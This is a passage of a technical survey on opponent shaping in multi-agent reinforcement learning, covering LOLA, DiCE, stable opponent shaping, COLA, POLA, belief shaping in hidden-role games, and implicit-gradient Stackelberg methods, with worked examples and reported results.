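Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained leaders on this game with both methods. Each leader's only parameter was the log-odds of playing 1. This parameterization multiplies all three averages by $p(1-p)$ and leaves their signs unchanged. Every leader started at $p = \tfrac12$ and made 1,000 updates with a step size of 0.1, each averaged over 64 episodes. For each of 25 random seeds, the two methods used the same stream of random numbers. Both methods ran the learning phase in full, so they differed only in which actions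 received credit.

Leaders that credited both actions finished with a mean value of 0.9891 out of a possible 1, while leaders that credited only the game finished at 0.0109. The mean difference within a seed was 0.9782, with a standard error of 0.00014. Following the exact expected gradient for the same number of steps also brings the value to about 0.989 with full credit and 0.011 without it, so larger batches would not have helped the second group.

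The game is deliberately small, with one parameter and no learned baseline. Gerstgrasser and colleagues caution that the experiment does not show that every optimiser needs credit for the actions in the learning phase. *Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2022) supports this caution. It studies a version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma in which the learner adopts its best reply immediately, with no visible learning period. The leader's payoffs have the same structure as in the one-action game, with each defection lowering the leader's payoff by 1 and each cooperation by the learner raising it by 2. The best commitment is tit-for-tat, because the threat of retaliation makes cooperation worthwhile for the learner.

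An ordinary policy gradient can't learn that threat. If the leader would retaliate reliably enough, the learner never defects, so the leader collects no data on retaliation. If the leader wouldn't, the learner defects in every round whatever the leader then does. Each retaliation then loses the leader a point, so all its data count against retaliating. Gerstgrasser and Parkes proved that both the basic policy gradient and tabular Q-learning fail in this game. When they put the learner's questions to the leader into the leader's training data, the action "defect after a defection" received credit for the whole game of cooperation that followed.

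They also hid the questions from the leader in a similar game and trained it with several algorithms. The reinforcement learning algorithms failed at every learning rate tried, but evolution strategies succeeded. Evolution strategies change all the parameters at random, play complete episodes, and move towards the changes that raised the total return. Because the learner responds to each altered policy, comparing the returns includes the response term without assigning credit to any single action.

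### When the omitted term is zero or harmless

The play-only estimate is unbiased exactly when $\mathbb{E}[R\,S_{\text{learn}}] = 0$. Scores have mean zero, so this means that the leader's return is uncorrelated with the scores of the actions the learner learned from. That can happen by coincidence at particular values of $\theta$, but it can also happen for general reasons.

The omitted term can be zero because the learner's response doesn't depend on the leader. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a case of this. The leader in its method, Meta-MAPG, also updates its own policy during the trial, so the gradient has three parts: the effect of the leader's current policy, the effect on its own later policies, and the effect on the other agents' later policies. An earlier method, Meta-PG, had only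 the first two. In Meta-PG's original experiments, the opponent improved between rounds by playing against copies of itself, without the leader, so the third part was zero. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) uses the same division and treats the last two parts together as a correction to the ordinary policy gradient.

The term is also zero if every response the learner might reach is worth the same to the leader. It is zero too when the two agents' interests are identical or exactly opposed and the learner has found its exact best reply, provided that reply is an interior optimum. A small change in the learner's policy then has no first-order effect on the learner's return, and so none on the leader's, which means $\partial f/\partial r = 0$. Danskin's theorem is the general form of this result. Its formula can fail if the leader's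 choice limits which replies are available to the learner. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2021) gives an example in which the formula gives a derivative of 2 everywhere, while the true derivative is $1 - 2x$ when $x$ is below $-\tfrac12$.

The omitted term can matter even when the agents' interests are opposed, if the learner is still adapting. Kim and colleagues tested a game in which each agent chooses one number, the leader's payoff is the product of the two, and the learner's payoff is minus the product. Each agent makes a single gradient update before scoring. Training with Meta-PG, which leaves out the third part (the leader's influence on the learner's update), made the leader perform worse. When the third part was included, training converged smoothly to a winning strategy.

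Even when the omitted term isn't zero, the direct term may still point roughly the right way. In *Learning in Stackelberg Mean Field Games*, Zeng, Evans and colleagues (2025) study one leader facing an infinitely large population of identical followers, such as a government setting rules for a market. Their algorithm updates the leader using only the direct term. They prove that it reaches a stationary point of the leader's true objective if the direct term and the full gradient always make an acute angle and neither is too small relative to the other. This condition, which they call *gradient alignment*, is weaker than the assumption in earlier work that leader and followers barely affect each other, but it is still demanding. The one-action game violates it at every $p$ between 0 and 1, where the direct term is −1 and the full derivative is +1. Stackelberg's market violates it at every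 output from 4, where simultaneous play ends up, to 6, the leader's best commitment. Checking the condition directly in a new game requires the full gradient, including the response term that the algorithm was designed to avoid computing.

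## Differentiating through a few of the learner's updates

A leader that knows the learner's update rule can calculate the response term directly, by simulating the update and differentiating the result. LOLA does this for a single update. Foerster and colleagues start from the look-ahead return with $K = 1$, which is $J^1(\theta, \phi + \Delta)$ with $\Delta = \eta\,\nabla_\phi J^2(\theta,\phi)$. If the step is small, a first-order expansion gives

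$$J^1(\theta, \phi + \Delta) \approx J^1(\theta,\phi) + \Delta^\top \nabla_\phi J^1(\theta,\phi).$$

Both $\Delta$ and $\nabla_\phi J^1$ depend on $\theta$, so differentiating produces three terms:

$$\underbrace{\nabla_\theta J^1}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{\eta\,(\nabla_\theta\nabla_\phi J^2)\,\nabla_\phi J^1}_{\text{shaping}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\nabla_\theta\nabla_\phi J^1)\,\Delta}_{\text{correction}}.$$

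The shaping term is LOLA's version of the response term. Its last factor, $\nabla_\phi J^1$, gives the changes in the learner's policy that would benefit the leader. The matrix $\nabla_\theta\nabla_\phi J^2$ has a row for each leader parameter and a column for each learner parameter. Its entries are mixed second derivatives that measure how a change in the leader's policy would change the learner's gradient. The step size $\eta$ sets how far the learner moves along that gradient. The correction term adjusts the direct term because the leader will face a slightly different learner. Foerster and colleagues drop it, although it later turned out to matter for stability.

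Conitzer's table gives a small example. If the leader plays Down with probability $p$ and the learner plays Right with probability $q$, then $J^1 = 1 - p + 2q$ and $J^2 = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. The learner's gradient with respect to $q$ is $2p - 1$, so the mixed derivative is 2. The leader gains 2 per unit of $q$, so its LOLA gradient with respect to $p$ is $-1 + 4\eta$. The leader therefore moves towards Down, the better commitment, only if the learner's step size $\eta$ is above one quarter. With a smaller step, the leader gains less from one learner update than the one point it loses by playing Down, even though many such updates would make up the loss.

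In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same shaping term favours reciprocity. By the earlier calculation, the learner gains from cooperating only if the leader is sufficiently more likely to cooperate after the learner cooperates ($p_C$) than after it defects ($p_D$). The leader benefits when the learner cooperates more, so the shaping term raises $p_C$ and lowers $p_D$, which moves the leader's policy towards tit-for-tat.

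### The sampled estimator and the first results

If the leader can't calculate the mixed derivative exactly, it can estimate it by applying the score-function trick twice. Let $S^\theta_t$ be the sum of the leader's scores up to round $t$, $S^\phi_t$ the same sum for the learner, and $r^2_t$ the learner's reward in that round. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\nabla_\phi J^2 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} r^2_t\; S^\theta_t\,(S^\phi_t)^\top\Big].$$

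This works because the agents draw their actions independently. The log-probability of an episode is a sum in which no term contains both $\theta$ and $\phi$, so differentiating the expected reward with respect to each in turn multiplies the reward by both scores.

Foerster and colleagues trained LOLA pairs as they had trained the naive pairs described earlier, with both exact and sampled gradients. On their payoff scale, each player gets −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. They also used repeated matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other if they don't. Its only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time.

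| Both agents | Prisoner's dilemma: reward per round | Prisoner's dilemma: tit-for-tat | Matching pennies: equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact gradient | −1.98 | 20.8% | 0% |
| LOLA, exact gradient | −1.06 | 81.0% | 98.8% |
| Naive, sampled | −1.98 | 20.0% | 13.2% |
| LOLA, sampled | −1.17 | 66.4% | 93.2% |

Each LOLA agent maximised only its own reward, with no bonus for cooperating. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 and the naive learner earned −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners did against each other, but the LOLA agent gained more.

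These agents had access to each other's parameters. Foerster and colleagues tested how much this mattered using the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent gains one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. LOLA agents with access to the parameters took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the other agent's policy from its past actions, they did so about 60% of the time.

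### Why differentiating a sampled return twice goes wrong

Deep learning libraries differentiate formulas automatically. But if a leader samples the learner's update, plays against the updated learner, and has the library differentiate the whole calculation using ordinary policy-gradient code, the method fails without any error message.

Such code usually builds a *surrogate loss*, which multiplies the log-probability of each sampled action by the return that followed, treating that return as a constant. Differentiating once with respect to $\phi$ gives the right estimate of the learner's gradient. But the leader's policy affected which returns occurred, and the surrogate loss omits this dependence. If the library then differentiates the learner's update with respect to $\theta$, it gets zero, and the shaping term disappears.

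*DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the general problem with one random draw. Let $x$ be 1 with probability $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, and let the payoff $f$ be $1-\theta$ if $x = 1$ and $1+\theta$ if $x = 0$. The expected payoff is $1 + \theta - 2\theta^2$, so its first derivative is $1 - 4\theta$ and its second is −4. Applying the surrogate method twice gives the correct first derivative but a second derivative of −2. The missing −2 is the average of $\nabla f$ times the score of $x$, which is lost because the code treats $f$ as a constant.

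Their repair is to multiply each reward by a factor that always equals 1 but has the right derivatives. Let $\ell_t$ be the summed log-probability of all actions by both agents up to round $t$. The factor is

$$m_t = \exp\big(\ell_t - \text{stop}(\ell_t)\big),$$

where $\text{stop}$ returns its input unchanged but tells the library to treat it as a constant. The exponent is zero, so $m_t = 1$. Its derivative is $m_t \nabla \ell_t$, which is the score, and because $m_t$ appears again in the result, the next derivative is right too. The learner's objective becomes $\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} m_t\, r^2_t$. Differentiating it with respect to $\phi$ and then $\theta$ reproduces the estimator above, with no derivation by hand.

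DiCE's estimates are still noisy. With 100,000 samples from the iterated prisoner's dilemma, they had a correlation of 0.999 with the true first derivatives and 0.97 with the true second derivatives. The original DiCE also needed complete sampled returns. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) can use a learned value function instead, which lets the user accept some bias to reduce variance.

### Looking several updates ahead

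The original LOLA used a one-step expansion with a hand-derived formula. DiCE makes it practical to anticipate several updates, in a method called LOLA-DiCE. The leader copies the learner's current parameters and plays a batch of simulated episodes against the copy. It then updates the copy with the gradient of the learner's return, keeping the update's dependence on $\theta$. After $K$ rounds of play and update, the leader plays a batch against the updated copy and differentiates its own return with respect to $\theta$, including through all $K$ updates.

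To see what this calculates, let $\phi_k$ be the copy after $k$ updates and let $G_k$ be the derivative of $\phi_k$ with respect to $\theta$. The copy starts from fixed parameters, so $G_0 = 0$. After that,

$$G_{k+1} = \big(I + \eta\,\nabla^2_{\phi} J^2\big)\,G_k + \eta\,\nabla_\phi\nabla_\theta J^2,$$

and the leader's gradient is $\nabla_\theta J^1 + G_K^\top \nabla_\phi J^1$. The second part of the recursion is the leader's new influence on the current update. The first part carries its earlier influence forward, because a learner that starts an update from a different policy also has a different gradient.

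In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA-DiCE agents reached high joint returns with batches of 64 episodes. The original LOLA needed about 4,000 and did not learn stably with 64. Meulemans and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA-DiCE agents cooperated when they anticipated a few updates but stopped cooperating when they anticipated many.

LOLA-DiCE also depends on simulating the learner accurately. It treats each of the learner's updates as an exact gradient step, but a real learner's step depends on the episodes it samples. Unless the leader's return is linear in the learner's parameters, the average return over those noisy steps differs from the return at the average step. Meulemans and colleagues consider the method's detailed derivatives an advantage when the leader's model of the learner is accurate, and potentially harmful when it isn't.

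### Leaving a good equilibrium

A *fixed point* of a game is a pair of policies at which both agents' own gradients are zero, so two naive learners would stay there. A fixed point is *stable* if it also meets a curvature condition, which makes it roughly like a local optimum. LOLA agents can leave stable fixed points because the shaping term usually isn't zero there.

Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, constructed a game that shows this. Two riders on a tandem face opposite directions and pedal with forces $x$ and $y$. Each wants to minimise a loss:

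$$L^1 = (x+y)^2 - 2x, \qquad L^2 = (x+y)^2 - 2y.$$

The squared term penalises them for working against each other, and the linear terms reward each for pedalling forwards. Every pair with $x + y = 1$ is a stable fixed point, with an average loss of 0. At such a point, each LOLA agent calculates that if it pedals harder, the other will ease off, so both pedal harder.

With the correction term included and $\alpha$ as both the learning rate and the anticipated step size, they settle where

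$$x + y = \frac{1 - 2\alpha}{1 - 4\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$ this is $4/3$ and the average loss is $4/9$, matching what Letcher and colleagues measured over 300 runs. If $\alpha$ is $1/4$ or more, the riders never settle.

Removing the shaping term while keeping the correction term gives an older method, LookAhead. LookAhead stays at fixed points because the anticipated step $\Delta$ is zero there, but its agents mostly defect in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Letcher and colleagues' method, *stable opponent shaping* (SOS), therefore keeps the shaping term but multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1, recalculated at every step. SOS reduces this number when the shaping term would push too strongly against the LookAhead direction, and shrinks it towards zero when the agents' ordinary gradients become small, as they do near a fixed point.

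Letcher and colleagues proved that SOS converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough and its steps are small enough. In the tandem game its average loss was 0, and in the prisoner's dilemma its policies and losses were almost identical to LOLA's. But the guarantee applies to bad fixed points as well as good ones, and ordinary gradients are small near mutual defection, where shaping is most useful. So Letcher and colleagues set a low threshold for the second rule in their prisoner's dilemma experiments, to avoid settling at poor fixed points.

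### Two agents that each assume the other is naive

When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly predicts the other's update because it assumes the other is a naive learner. Earlier work had suggested that this inconsistency is why LOLA leaves fixed points. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher et al., 2022) tested that explanation by removing the inconsistency.

One approach is to go up a level. A second-order LOLA agent assumes that the other is a LOLA agent, a third-order agent assumes that the other is second-order, and so on. If the updates converge as the order rises, then in the limit each agent predicts the other correctly. More precisely, a pair of update rules $f_1$ and $f_2$ is *consistent* if

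$$f_1 = -\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_1} L^1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + f_2), \qquad f_2 = -\alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_2} L^2(\theta_1 + f_1, \theta_2),$$

where each rule depends on both agents' parameters and the derivatives take that into account.

The sequence doesn't always converge. Willi and colleagues measured how badly each order violated these equations in the tandem game. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the squared error fell from 0.08 for LOLA to 0.000002 at sixth order. With $\alpha = 1$, it rose from 128 to 131,072. Each further order also requires higher derivatives. COLA instead trains two neural networks to output updates that minimise the error in the two equations. This needs only second derivatives, and the error was below $10^{-13}$ at every step size they tried in the tandem game.

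Willi and colleagues proved that consistent agents can still leave the fixed points, and the tandem game shows why. If the updates are linear in $x + y$, agents using the limit of the higher-order sequence settle at an average loss of exactly $2\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$ that is 0.2, which is better than LOLA's 4/9 but worse than the 0 of the fixed points. Each rider correctly predicts that pedaling harder will make the other ease off, so it still has a reason to pedal harder.

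COLA converged over a wider range of step sizes than LOLA. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, it reached a nearly optimal total payoff but, unlike LOLA, did not find tit-for-tat.

### The same policy in different coordinates

A gradient step depends on how an agent parameterizes its policy as well as on the policy itself. Suppose both players in Conitzer's table are at even odds and the learner's step size is 1. If the learner's parameter is the probability $q$, the leader's LOLA gradient is $-1 + 4 = 3$, and the leader moves towards Down. If the parameter is the log-odds of $q$, the same step size changes $q$ only one sixteenth as much, so the gradient is $-1 + \tfrac14 = -0.75$ and the leader moves towards Up.

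A researcher can choose a step size that works for a table of five probabilities, but this is harder for a neural network, where the effect of a step on behaviour varies from one weight to another and changes during training. POLA, by Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022), addresses this with *proximal* updates. An agent picks the policy that maximises its return minus a penalty for changing its action probabilities, rather than moving a set distance in parameter space. The penalty depends on the action probabilities, so relabelling the parameters doesn't change which policy is chosen. In the example, suppose the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of the difference between two distributions, with weight $1/\eta$. For small changes, the leader's gradient is then $-1 + \eta$ in both coordinate systems. The drawback is that every anticipated update requires solving a small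 optimisation problem.

### Leaders that also learn, and leaders that pay

Everything so far holds the leader's own policy fixed while it looks ahead. Meta-MAPG, which trains only the leader's starting policy, also has to account for the leader's later updates. Suppose each agent makes one update, so that $\theta' = \theta + \delta\,\nabla_\theta J^1(\theta,\phi)$ and $\phi' = \phi + \eta\,\nabla_\phi J^2(\theta,\phi)$, and the leader wants a high return afterwards. By the chain rule,

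$$\frac{d}{d\theta}J^1(\theta',\phi') = \big(I + \delta\,\nabla^2_\theta J^1\big)\nabla_\theta J^1(\theta',\phi') + \eta\,(\nabla_\theta\nabla_\phi J^2)\,\nabla_\phi J^1(\theta',\phi').$$

The term with $\delta$ is the starting policy's effect on the leader's own learning, and the term with $\eta$ is its effect on the learner.

This explains why leaving out the learner's part made the leader perform worse in the game described earlier. In that game, the leader chooses $x$, the learner chooses $y$, and their payoffs are $xy$ and $-xy$. Suppose $y = 1$ and both step sizes are 0.5. After the updates, the leader has $x + 0.5$ and the learner has $1 - 0.5x$. Without the last term, the leader keeps raising $x$ as long as the learner's updated value is positive. It stops at $x = 2$, where that value and the leader's payoff are both 0. The leader would have earned 0.5 by staying at $x = 0$. With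 the last term, it stops at $x = 0.75$ and earns 0.78.

The leader can also influence the learner by changing its rewards. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang et al., 2022), a central planner adds payments to the agents' rewards and differentiates through their policy updates to raise social welfare. Suppose a planner pays $w$ for each act of cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2. The learner's gradient with respect to its probability of cooperating is $w - 1$. The payment is a transfer, so it doesn't change total welfare when behaviour is fixed. The direct term is therefore zero, and a planner that ignored learning would have no gradient to follow. Each extra act of cooperation adds 1 to welfare, so the shaping term is $\eta$.

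### Shaping beliefs

None of this requires the learner's changing state to be a list of policy parameters. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, give the general form. Let $h_t$ be any state that determines the learner's behaviour, and let it change by a differentiable rule $h_{t+1} = U(h_t, \theta, \xi_t)$, where $\xi_t$ is what the learner observes. Then

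$$\nabla_\theta J^1(\theta, h_t) = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J^1}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{(\nabla_\theta h_t)^\top\,\nabla_{h} J^1}_{\text{shaping}}, \qquad \nabla_\theta h_{t+1} = \frac{\partial U}{\partial h_t}\nabla_\theta h_t + \frac{\partial U}{\partial \theta}.$$

LOLA is the case in which $h$ is $\phi$ and $U$ is a gradient step. The formula treats the observations $\xi_t$ as fixed. If they include the leader's sampled actions, the probabilities of those actions also depend on $\theta$, and the gradient needs score-function terms to account for that dependence.

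Sane and colleagues use the formula in games where players have hidden roles. The state is an observer's belief about the leader's role $z$, and the update is Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(z) = \frac{b_{\text{old}}(z)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid z)}{\sum_y b_{\text{old}}(y)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid y)}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid z)$ is the probability that a leader with role $z$ would take the observed action $a$ in the current situation.

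Suppose loyal players approve a proposal 80% of the time and spies 40%, and an observer thinks the leader is equally likely to be loyal or a spy. If the leader votes to approve, the probability that the leader is a spy falls to 33%, and if the leader votes to reject, it rises to 75%. If spies approved 70% of the time, the figures would be 47% and 60%, so the observer would learn less from the vote.

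The D-BOS method trains a network to predict the leader's future reward from its observation and the observers' estimated beliefs. The method then simulates $k$ belief updates, differentiates the predicted reward through them, and adds the resulting gradient to the update of PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm. The leader is not rewarded for deception itself, so it may learn to hide its role from enemies and reveal it to allies. A belief over a few roles also has far fewer values than a neural network has parameters. But the beliefs come from the leader's model of the observers, who may not follow Bayes' rule. These beliefs also change during a single episode, so the method shapes what others infer about the leader rather than the policies they learn over many episodes.

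The experiments compared D-BOS with plain PPO and with Bayesian Belief Manipulation (BBM), which pays the agent for misleading observers at every step. Avalon is a five-player game in which two spies try to sabotage the missions of three loyal players. In Rescue-the-General, one agent tries to kill a general before a team of four can rescue him. The third game was a version of the Coin Game with three observers. The table gives means and standard errors:

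| | Avalon: win rate | Rescue-the-General: win rate | Coin Game: return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.343 ± 0.032 | 0.101 ± 0.042 | −4.96 ± 0.15 |
| BBM | 0.243 ± 0.098 | 0.047 ± 0.011 | −5.31 ± 0.29 |
| D-BOS, $k=1$ | 0.363 ± 0.110 | 0.185 ± 0.073 | −5.00 ± 0.25 |
| D-BOS, $k=3$ | 0.423 ± 0.088 | 0.205 ± 0.138 | −5.01 ± 0.20 |
| D-BOS, $k=5$ | 0.413 ± 0.039 | 0.066 ± 0.016 | −4.23 ± 0.85 |
| D-BOS, $k=1$, separate observer views | 0.557 ± 0.048 | – | – |
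| D-BOS, $k=3$, separate observer views | 0.507 ± 0.012 | – | – |

The clearest gain over PPO is in Avalon, when the leader estimates what each observer sees instead of assuming they all see what it sees. With $k = 1$, this version won 49%, 53% and 65% of games in its three training runs, compared with 34%, 29% and 40% for PPO. Most of the other differences from PPO are small relative to their standard errors.

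Here too, looking further ahead can make the leader's estimates less accurate. Sane and colleagues prove that if the leader misjudges the log-probabilities in each belief update by at most $\varepsilon$, its estimate of the belief can be off by up to $2k\varepsilon$ after $k$ updates. They attribute the drop at $k = 5$ in Rescue-the-General, where the agents see only a small part of a large map, to this accumulation of errors.

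Sane and colleagues did not compare D-BOS with LOLA or its successors, which they judged too computationally demanding to run in these games. They also trained the observers alongside the leader, so the win rates don't show how well the leader would do against players it hadn't trained with.

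## Differentiating through a finished response or an equilibrium

A leader that looks a few updates ahead accounts only for the learner's reaction within those updates. If the learner will keep adapting until it can no longer improve, the leader can calculate the full reaction without simulating any updates. The learner's own gradient is zero at a finished response, and this condition determines how the response shifts when the leader's policy changes. Differentiating the condition gives the *implicit gradient*.

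### From the learner's first-order condition

Let $\phi^*(\theta)$ be the learner's finished response to $\theta$. If it is an interior optimum, then

$$\nabla_\phi J^2(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)) = 0.$$

A small change in $\theta$ affects the left side directly and also through $\phi^*$. The two effects must cancel for the gradient to stay at zero:

$$\nabla_\phi\nabla_\theta J^2 + \big(\nabla^2_\phi J^2\big)\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -\big(\nabla^2_\phi J^2\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi\nabla_\theta J^2.$$

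The mixed derivative measures how strongly the leader's change pushes on the learner's gradient. The learner then moves until the curvature of its own return balances the push, so it moves a long way if its return is nearly flat and only slightly if its return is sharply peaked. By the chain rule, the leader's gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J^1 - (\nabla_\theta\nabla_\phi J^2)\,\big(\nabla^2_\phi J^2\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi J^1.$$

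This is LOLA's gradient with the step size $\eta$ replaced by the negative inverse of the learner's second derivative. In *bilevel optimisation*, where the solution of one problem feeds into another, this total derivative is called the *hypergradient*.

The second derivative requires the most computation, because for a learner with 10,000 parameters it is a matrix with 100 million entries. Software can avoid inverting this matrix by solving $(\nabla^2_\phi J^2)\,v = \nabla_\phi J^1$ for the vector $v$ with a method such as conjugate gradient, which only needs products of the matrix with vectors. The leader also doesn't have to store the learner's past updates, which it would need if it differentiated through them.

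If the leader has only sampled games, it can estimate the mixed derivative with the product of scores that LOLA uses. The second derivative has a similar formula. If $R^{(2)}$ is the learner's return in an episode and $S$ is the sum of its scores, then

$$\nabla^2_\phi J^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[R^{(2)}\,(S S^\top + \nabla_\phi S)\big].$$

The gradient estimate can be biased even if each term in the formula is estimated without bias, because the formula inverts the curvature. If the true curvature is 1 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the inverse averages 1.33 instead of 1.

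### A comparison with look-ahead

Suppose the leader chooses a number $x$ and earns $y - x^2/2$, and the learner chooses $y$ and earns $-(y-x)^2/2$. The learner's gradient is $x - y$, so it eventually settles at $y = x$. The leader therefore ends up with $x - x^2/2$, which is highest at $x = 1$. With a learner step size of 0.1, the different gradients lead to these results:

| Leader's gradient | Assumed change in $y$ per unit of $x$ | Where the leader stops | Leader's value once the learner settles |
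|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One look-ahead step | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| Ten look-ahead steps | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.439 |
| Implicit | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The learner behaves the same way in every row, and only the leader's forecast differs. The leader's gradient is its assumed value of $dy/dx$ minus $x$, so the leader stops where $x$ equals that value. Each simulated update closes a tenth of the remaining gap between $y$ and $x$, so the assumed $dy/dx$ is $1 - 0.9^K$ after $K$ updates. For the implicit gradient, the learner's second derivative is −1 and the mixed derivative is 1, so the formula gives exactly 1.

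If the learner's step size were 0.01, ten look-ahead steps would take the leader only to 0.096, while the implicit gradient would still take it to 1. The implicit gradient suits a leader that cares about the return against the finished response, but in a short trial it gives the leader full credit for changes that the learner won't have time to make.

The unrolled gradient approaches the implicit gradient as the number of unrolled updates grows, provided the learner converges steadily. Near a finished response, each update multiplies the error in the unrolled derivative by $I + \eta\nabla^2_\phi J^2$. The error shrinks to zero if all eigenvalues of the learner's second derivative lie between $-2/\eta$ and 0, but it may shrink very slowly. With a step size of 0.1, the leader must simulate about 23,000 updates to remove 90% of the error in a direction with curvature −0.001.

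If the learner's steps are too large, unrolling doesn't converge. With a step size of 2 in the example, the learner bounces forever between two values on either side of $x$, and the unrolled derivative alternates between 2 and 0. The implicit gradient still gives a response of 1, even though the learner never settles.

### Stackelberg actor-critic and policy-gradient methods

*Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021) applies the implicit gradient inside a single reinforcement learner. An actor-critic algorithm trains one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to predict their returns. The usual actor update treats the critic as fixed. Zheng and colleagues make the actor the leader, so its gradient also includes how the critic's predictions will change once the critic is refitted to the new policy. The actor affects the critic's loss by changing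 which episodes occur, and the paper gives a score-function formula for that effect.

A critic is an easier follower than another agent because it minimises a squared prediction error, which tends to have well-behaved curvature. In simulated control tasks, the versions in which the actor leads matched or beat the standard algorithms. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, the Stackelberg version with one critic update per actor update beat the ordinary version with 80. The Stackelberg version did best on every task when the critic made several updates between actor updates, as expected, since its formula assumes the critic has finished responding. The convergence guarantee is local and requires a start close enough to a stable equilibrium, unbiased gradient estimates, and actor steps that become vanishingly small relative to the critic's.

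Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, used the same formula with two agents. The leader learns to control a vehicle, and an adversary changes its environment to make the task harder. If the adversary only minimises the leader's return, it may create situations that no agent could solve. So the adversary also receives a reward when a third agent, trained in the same environment, does well.

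In a highway-merging task, a purely hostile adversary learned to block the lane before the leader's car could enter it, and the car learned only to hit the end of the ramp. With the new objective and the implicit gradient, the car learned to merge and then move quickly to the far lane. That comparison changed both the game and the gradient, but a second experiment, on landing a spacecraft with delayed controls, kept the new game and varied only the training method. The implicit gradient gave more stable training and less variable results over five runs than ordinary gradients did. The adversary made only one update for each leader update, so the leader applied the implicit-gradient formula before the adversary had finished learning its response.

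Both papers add a multiple of the identity, $\lambda I$, to the learner's curvature before inverting it, because small errors in a curvature close to zero can greatly change the calculated response. Suppose the learner's second derivative is −0.01 and the mixed derivative is 1, so the true response is 100. If the estimate of the second derivative is off by 0.02, it may be +0.01, which gives a response of −100. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an error of that size in either direction gives a response between about 8 and 11. This has the right sign but captures only about a tenth of the leader's true influence.

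In the quadratic example, a leader with this correction stops at $x = 1/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 9$, it stops at 0.1, the same point as with one look-ahead step. Huang and colleagues note that, in general, as $\lambda$ rises, the update first resembles LOLA's and eventually becomes the ordinary policy gradient.

### Several responses and sudden jumps

The first-order condition may have more than one solution. Suppose the learner earns $xy - (y^2-1)^2/4$. It then prefers $y$ near 1 or −1, and a positive $x$ makes it favor 1. The gradient with respect to $y$ is zero when $y^3 - y = x$, and the implicit derivative of the learner's response is $1/(3y^2 - 1)$.

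At $x = 0$, both $y = 1$ and $y = -1$ are best replies, and the derivative at each is one half. The condition also holds at $y = 0$, where the formula gives −1. But that point is a local minimum of the learner's return, so a learner that climbs its gradient would leave it after any disturbance. A leader can rule it out by checking the sign of the second derivative, but the formula doesn't show which of the two best replies the learner will choose. Unrolling the learner's updates can show which, because the simulation starts from the learner's current policy.

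If the leader slowly raises $x$ while the learner is near −1, a gradient learner stays on the lower branch until $x$ reaches 0.385, where that branch disappears. A learner that always found its exact best reply would switch to 1 as soon as $x$ became positive. At $x = 0.38$, the implicit derivative on the lower branch has risen from 0.5 to 5.3, and it grows without limit as $x$ approaches 0.385. Once $x$ passes that threshold, the gradient learner moves from −0.58 to 1.15. If the leader benefits from a higher $y$, it may gain more from this jump than it gained along the whole branch, but the derivative doesn't measure the jump's size.

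### Learners that keep some randomness

We can smooth out jumps by assuming that the learner also values randomness in its actions. *Entropy regularisation* adds $\beta$ times the entropy of the learner's policy to its reward, for some $\beta > 0$. In Conitzer's table, where the leader plays Down with probability $p$, the learner then plays Right with probability $q = 1/(1 + e^{-(2p-1)/\beta})$ instead of switching abruptly at $p = \tfrac12$. The leader's implicit gradient becomes $-1 + 4q(1-q)/\beta$.

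| Entropy weight $\beta$ | Leader's best $p$ | Leader's value there | Gradient ascent finds it from any $p$ above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.682 | 2.27 | 0.318 |
| 0.01 | 0.530 | 2.47 | 0.470 |

With a lower entropy weight $\beta$, the leader can get closer to the payoff limit of 2.5 against an exact best reply, but the good commitment is harder to find. From $p = 0.4$, a leader with $\beta = 0.1$ climbs to 0.682, while one with $\beta = 0.01$ falls to 0 and earns 1. A leader that started with the higher weight and gradually lowered it would reach the better value. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a schedule and proves convergence to a stationary point of the problem without entropy. That point can still be poor, since a leader that starts at $p = 0.2$ in this game ends at 0 with either weight.

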